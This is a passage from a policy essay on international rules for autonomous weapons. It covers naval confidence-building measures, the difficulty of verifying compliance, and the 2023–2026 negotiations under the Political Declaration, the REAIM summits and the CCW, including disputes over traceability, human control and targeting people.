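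They worried that a machine cannot interpret an order such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war". A captain who receives that order can decide that a particular provocation is not worth a shot. An autonomous boat will follow its programming even when its owners would have wanted something else, and the other side may mistake the result for a deliberate decision.

Horowitz and Scharre also drew on maritime prize law, which for centuries governed which vessels warships and privateers could attack or seize. Their crews spent long periods out of reach of their governments, so the rules had to work without constant instructions. The best rules would be self-enforcing, because a country that broke them would hurt itself. For example, an army that kills prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death.

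One such rule would be for autonomous ships to fire only after someone fires at them. If every country adopted it, nobody would have a reason to shoot first. But the rule relies on each ship knowing when it is under attack. Suppose autonomous boats from two countries meet 500 times a year, and each boat wrongly detects an attack once in 10,000 meetings. There are 1,000 chances of an error each year, so the chance of at least one is

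1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

The other boat would then correctly return fire, and both governments could sincerely claim that theirs had fired second. They would need synchronised clocks and reliable logs to find out what had happened. A less ambitious rule would require a boat to move away and alert a person before firing, though its owner might lose some boats.

The naval rules also need to be written in a form that software can apply. Captains can judge what "well clear" means from the weather, speed and the size of the other ship, but software needs explicit criteria, perhaps starting with a minimum distance of 500 metres. A rival who learns that distance can exploit it, for instance by placing ships so that an uncrewed boat has no permitted route out of a channel. The agreement would therefore also need a rule against deliberately trapping uncrewed vessels, and a way for them to answer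 signals. Shugart recommends common radio frequencies for this and a way to show that the operators have lost control of a vessel.

Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that countries might abandon the rules when following them put them at a disadvantage. Prize law broke down in the First World War because submarines had to surface to comply, which made them easy to attack. Shugart likewise expects that China, the United States or both might set such measures aside in a serious crisis between them.

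Little work has been done on the proposal. A charity funded a $100,000 grant to explore it, and Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that one participant in the workshop that followed believed people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems than in all the time before. In 2024 Shugart recommended starting with a unilateral declaration by the United States, coordinated with allies, and then making small changes to existing arrangements with China.

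### What a rival can check from outside

The comparison with mines is weakest on checking compliance. If a rival allowed it, an inspector could take 404 devices from a warehouse and test them. The results would stay valid for some time, because changing the timers in 100,000 mines takes months and requires workers and parts. A government could change the limits in 100,000 drones with a software update in minutes, and the drones would look the same afterwards.

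Allies could exchange hashes of their weapons' software, but rivals could not rely on this, because a hostile government could run one file and send the hash of another. To rule that out, an inspector would need to examine the computer inside the weapon, probably more than once, and few governments would give a rival that much access to their sensors and code.

This difference can be overstated, because none of the mine and munition agreements above gives one party a right to inspect another's weapons. A mine's timer is easy to check in principle, but outsiders mostly learned about it after a war, by collecting mines that had failed. They could examine captured drones similarly, though their owner might have encrypted the software or programmed it to erase itself.

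Horowitz and Scharre reply that others can observe a system's conduct even when they cannot inspect its code. A radar operator can measure how close an autonomous boat comes to a ferry without knowing whether the boat follows written rules or a trained model. The 1972 agreement worked this way, since each navy could film what the other's captains did without being able to read their orders.

How far this reply succeeds depends on which part of the envelope an agreement tries to limit.

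| Part of the envelope | What a rival can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | What the weapon has fired at | What else its software would accept as a target |
| Area | Its position and course | Whether anything prevents it from leaving the area |
| Time | When it is on patrol | When it may fire by itself |
| Number of engagements | Shots fired and sometimes the weapons it carries | Any cap below its supply of ammunition |
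| Surroundings | How it behaves near ferries and fishing boats | How it would behave in conditions nobody has seen |
| Human role | Whether someone answers the radio | Whether a person must approve each shot |

Shugart reaches similar conclusions. He thinks outsiders could verify a craft's position, motion, markings, broadcasts and routine behaviour, and the weapons on some craft. They probably could not readily verify whether a craft was controlled remotely or autonomously, or what rules it would follow in an emergency. An agreement that required a person to approve each shot could therefore lead to accusations that neither side could prove or refute.

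Observation also takes time. Suppose a rival's boats keep at least 500 metres away in 300 independent encounters. By the calculation used for the gulls, this gives 95 per cent confidence that they break the rule less than once in 100 encounters. If an update then makes them break it once in 20, observers who see two encounters a week would wait ten weeks on average for the first breach. That delay is acceptable for a rule about distance, where the first breach may be only a near miss, but much worse for a rule about targets, where the boats may sink a ferry the first time they break it.

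Routine encounters also reveal little about what the boat would do under attack. Shugart mentions that an adversary may force a reaction to study it, which would create the kind of incident the agreement was meant to prevent. The rules should therefore forbid mock attacks on uncrewed craft, as the 1972 agreement does for ships.

Physical limits can cover a little more. A drone whose battery lasts 40 minutes cannot search all day, and a boat with four missiles can fire only four before it returns to port. A gun with a steel stop on its mount cannot turn towards a neighbour's coast until someone removes the stop. These limits resemble a mine's timer or the cap of nine submunitions, because cheating on a large scale would take parts, labour and time that a rival might notice.

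Such limits still have drawbacks. Four missiles may be too few to defend a ship, and a short battery life might force crews to launch dangerously close to the enemy. The limits also can't stop a boat from firing its first missile at the wrong ship. Preventing that depends on the owner's tests, records and reviews, which a rival can't check from outside.

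## International texts on autonomous weapons since 2023

A government that cannot check a rival's tests and records can still ask the rival to promise to run the tests and keep the records. Since 2023, states have addressed such promises in an American-led declaration, at a series of summits and in expert talks in Geneva. None of the texts is legally binding. The American-led declaration is the most explicit about records. The Geneva talks produced the most detailed limits on engagements, though the experts dropped several safeguards in the final hours.

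### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. The first version called for auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation, which would make up much of a development record. A revised version that November specified that each country's own "relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit them. This wording is weak because an officer in the office that bought the weapon could carry out the audit. Directive 3000.09 has a similar phrase and the same weakness.

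The declaration also calls for military AI to have explicit, well-defined uses, and for forces to test it within those uses throughout its life. This resembles a validated envelope, but it does not require limits on time, area or number of engagements. An air force that wrote "defence of airfields against drones" could claim to have defined the use without specifying weather conditions such as fog.

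By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China, India and Russia had not. It is unclear how active the declaration still is. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* refers to capacity-building work "previously done" under it, which suggests that this work has stopped or slowed. The declaration has no expiry date, so other governments can still ask its endorsers whether they have kept their commitments.

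The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023, produced a call to action that mostly encouraged governments to develop their own policies. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, China endorsed it but abstained from the next document, the Blueprint for Action, which more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed in Seoul in 2024. The blueprint called for relevant personnel to be able to understand, explain and trace a system's outputs. That is more like keeping an operating log than a development record, because a crew could trace an alert to a camera image without knowing what data the model was trained on.

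The third summit took place in Spain in February 2026, five months late (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its Pathways to Action, CIGI reports. The text emphasised human control, clear military command and thorough risk assessment, according to BTW Media, and neither the United States nor China signed it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments favour responsible AI but fear being at a disadvantage if their enemies ignore the rules.

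That fear is more reasonable for limits than for records. A base that caps its guns at six engagements may lose aircraft to an enemy that sends ten drones. Keeping good test records takes time and money, but it helps an army avoid buying weapons that don't work.

### The rolling text of December 2025

The Geneva talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose protocols restrict mines. In 2023 its parties told a group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) to agree on elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, drafted a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), has five parts, which delegates call boxes.

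Box III contains most of an engagement envelope. Under Box III, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously. They should confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and ensure that it can be deactivated in time or can destroy or disable itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. A jammer could perhaps still learn to recognise a new drone signal, but a human would have to authorise it to jam another band.

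The box gives no values for these limits, unlike the rules on scattered mines in Amended Protocol II. A month-long search of a whole province could therefore satisfy it, and could also satisfy the American clause on time and area. A firmer clause prohibits using a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of armed conflict requires. That might rule out the month-long search, but governments would have to agree on what the law requires.

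Box IV recommends legal reviews, tests with realistic simulations, training for operators and measures against bias in data sets. It also recommends a new review after any modification that significantly changes how a weapon selects targets or what effects it has. This would help answer whether retraining creates a new weapon, because a change like the one from weights 7 to weights 8 would probably be significant enough to need one.

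Under Box V, states "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of armed conflict. But none of the five boxes expressly requires anyone to keep a development record. A state could test a gun, discard the results and still have followed the recommendation on testing. An effective investigation arguably requires records, but an implied duty doesn't specify how long to keep them or whether to include failed tests.

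The description of the weapons in Box I changed too. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the campaign group Article 36, shows that the July 2024 version also covered weapons that needed only "nominal human input" after activation. The December 2025 version does not include that wording, so a gun whose operator approves every target within four seconds might fall outside it.

### What happened to traceability

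The version of 26 November 2024 still covered traceability, which Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, a briefing for the March 2025 session, counted among the draft's core elements, along with predictability, reliability and explainability. According to Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), under an earlier text states were to make the weapons' effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". This clause did not call for an auditable record, because it covered tracing a weapon's effects rather than a developer's claims to the evidence. But investigators usually need the model version and its test history to trace an effect to its cause, so the clause gave states a reason to keep both.

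The sentence was missing by the revision of 18 December 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists only changes to Box I between the May text and the end of the September session, so the sentence was probably removed in the December revision. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the chair told observers he had streamlined Box III to avoid duplication and had separated legal from ethical obligations. Some participants objected that agreed language on traceability had been removed.

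Duplication explains only part of the deletion. The December text still covered predictability, by calling for the people responsible to be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects, but none of its clauses covered traceability.

The wording seems to have returned in 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a new rolling text dated 5 June and draft reports dated 7 July and 3 September. The final report "removes references to predictability, reliability, explainability, and traceability", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). American and Russian diplomats deleted "predictable and reliable" during the last 15 hours of talks, according to a Washington Post investigation relayed in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN* (Yu, 2026). Traceability was therefore probably removed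 twice, first in the chair's editing and then in the final negotiations.

The second deletion is odd because the Pentagon's own directive calls for auditable technology and realistic tests. Tan, relaying the same investigation, notes that several of the directive's provisions resemble those the diplomats removed. The Americans may therefore have objected to an international standard rather than to the practice itself. The Pentagon was also rewriting its directive at the time, and a matching international text would have made those provisions more awkward to weaken.

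### The final report of September 2026

The experts finished in a closed session, without UN cameras or civil society observers. Tan reports that the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The chair had stopped the official clock on Friday evening, so the report is dated 4 September although the meeting ended early the next morning.

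The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. At the meeting, the chair listed the elements that remained: a description of the weapons, prohibitions, a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures on risk and accountability. France named several subjects that were missing or needed more work. The table compares the December text with these accounts and with Human Rights Watch's.

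| Subject | December 2025 text | Final report, by these accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Target types, duration, area and number of engagements | States should limit them | Not among the deletions that France and Human Rights Watch listed |
| Changes the weapon makes to its mission parameters | None that are significant without human intervention | Missing, according to France |
| Legal review after a modification | Recommended if the effect is significant | Missing, according to France. The United States wanted more time on it. |
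| Tests | Recommended, with realistic simulations | Technical details missing, according to France |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed, though the chair said that measures for various life stages remained |
| Traceability | Absent | Removed again |
| Ethical considerations | States should give them due regard | Removed |

The limits on target types, time, area and number therefore probably survived in some form, though Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. The deletions affect development records more, because the report no longer mentions development or reviews of modified weapons and so gives an inspector little reason to ask what happened between weights 7 and weights 8.

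The experts took months to reach a compromise on the human role. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March 2026 the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The experts settled on "control and human judgment", which Italy's delegate described as something people exercise "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could include setting an engagement envelope in advance, but it could also excuse a commander who sets a very loose one.

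The report's description of autonomous weapons excludes those whose users have chosen a specific target or specific group of targets. United Nations transcripts show that on the last day the chair explained that a specific group is one the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the weapon picks its own targets. A drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts had seen would therefore fall outside the description, at least until the tanks scattered.

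Norway had given a stricter reading on 1 September, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It considers targets a single group if they are together in space and time, like a convoy on a road. Three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not form one, even if the operator had chosen each of them. Under this reading, a swarm that hunted the scattered tanks one by one would probably count as autonomous.

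The same debate covered software that directs separate munitions. Article 36 had worried that "an integrated combination" of weapon and technology might be read as a single physical unit. Several delegations now preferred to describe the components as ones that "operate together". Under this wording, a targeting program and the munition it directs would count as one autonomous weapon, which is not clearly the case under the American categories.

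It is less certain that the description covers jammers. The chair had added "with lethal force" to it, and Belgium objected that this could exclude cyber and less-than-lethal weapons. On the last day, the chair explained that what matters is a weapon's capability, not its main purpose. A drone that can kill would therefore count even when it attacks an empty building, but a jammer that can only transmit might not if the final wording requires lethal force.

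### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties had to decide in November what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, leading to a draft protocol that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

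Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Bruun and colleagues count 42 states parties behind a joint statement in September 2025. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons at mid-point* that 98 states supported a binding instrument, though Jurist describes the 98 as supporting or open to one. The CCW works by consensus, so any party could block negotiations despite this support.

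*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night. A proposed "framework protocol" became a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2:00 on Saturday 21 November, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations.

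The experts will therefore develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that governments will have to pursue one elsewhere.

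That may be too pessimistic about the content. The new mandate lets the experts return to reviews of modified weapons, which both France and the United States have said need more work, and the experts could also restore traceability. But strong opposition from either the United States or Russia is likely to defeat a clause, as it did in September.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that the law of armed conflict already covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms at the Review Conference. In September, the United States had asked for more time to work out how existing law applies, with expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about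 national practice.

India's position is partly similar. It supported endorsing the September report but wanted further deliberation, with time for states to compare how they apply the agreed elements. It warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research. The outdated 1907 rules on contact mines lend some support to this caution.

China's position is harder to classify. At the preparatory meeting it supported developing rules within the CCW and sought a mandate that every party could accept. In a 2022 working paper it had proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, whose features included having no means of termination once started. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, so such a ban might not constrain China much. On 1 September it opposed making the moment of engagement part of the test for excluding a weapon. It argued that some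 weapons have waited for their targets since the First World War, so the change would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the description.

In reply to the general argument, Austria said that states need legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches". In the invented airfield example, for instance, Countries A and B could apply the same law and still choose different limits. This may be acceptable, because their circumstances and views of risk may differ. Existing law is weaker on records. It requires a commander to take feasible precautions, but it does not clearly require the air force to keep records of the failed tests from which the commander could learn which precautions to take.

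### Whether the limits must be binding

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want a treaty because a government can drop a voluntary limit when it becomes inconvenient. American policy on military AI has already changed. The United States voted for a UN resolution on the subject in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, which it said risked "creating a global governance" system, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting against the 2025 resolution.

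The December text mixed duties with recommendations. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked states to make the reviews and tests in that box mandatory. Human Rights Watch pointed out that legal reviews are already compulsory for parties to Additional Protocol I, so saying that states "should" conduct them could make an existing duty look optional.

Türkiye, by contrast, stated before the report's adoption that the word "must" reflected only obligations that each state already had, and that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data. It also opposed using the report as a step towards a binding instrument. Its concern about trade secrets need not rule out a duty to keep records, because a state could preserve a gun's model weights, tests and approvals for its own inspector general without giving them to another country.

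A treaty might bind only the states that need it least, which is a weakness of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. A voluntary text that includes the United States, Russia and China could affect more weapons if they followed it. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. For example, states could bind themselves to keep records and investigate incidents, but leave the range and duration of each envelope to national policy. The binding commitments would reveal few military secrets, and commanders could still adapt to new threats.

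States that want binding rules could also pursue them outside the CCW's expert group. Panama suggested considering Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of parties can call a conference on a new protocol, though they might still need consensus to adopt one. The General Assembly does not require consensus, and 163 states supported a resolution there on 29 October 2026, according to Løvold. Governments could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did over anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia, India and South Africa oppose parallel talks, although South Africa wants a clear mandate to negotiate.

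### Whether weapons may select people as targets

The most specific proposal for an engagement envelope is to exclude people as targets. Before the September session, ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. Human Rights Watch also wants such a ban, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. In August the UN and the Red Cross appealed for binding rules, and The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes a warning that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

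The December text had gone partway towards this by recommending that states restrict the weapons to "military objects". Read literally, that rules out soldiers as targets, because a person is not an object. But the recommendation was not binding, and its stated purpose was to protect civilians and civilian objects, so a government could argue that it did not cover enemy combatants.

The argument against a ban is that enemy soldiers are generally lawful targets, and the law does not protect them from a weapon merely because it chooses its own targets. Using machines to hold a trench might also save an army's own soldiers. But a soldier may surrender or be wounded, a civilian may carry a rifle, and current weapons cannot reliably recognise these situations. The dignity argument would still apply if engineers solved that problem, but the practical argument is enough to support a ban for now.

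Under a ban on targeting people directly, an autonomous weapon could still attack a tank and kill its crew, even if they were about to surrender. But the ban would remove the targets whose legal status changes fastest, and it would be easier to write into a weapon's target list than a rule on proportionality.

The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships, excluding those that qualify only by use or location, such as bridges. The November 2024 version of the rolling text included this restriction, but the December 2025 version referred only to military objects. The difference affects the airfield guns because many attack drones are shop-bought models with explosives attached, and lawyers could disagree about whether such a drone is military by nature or only by use. A treaty with this restriction should therefore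 state that weapons defending a base may engage armed drones of any make. Otherwise, it could forbid one of the more easily justified uses of autonomous weapons.
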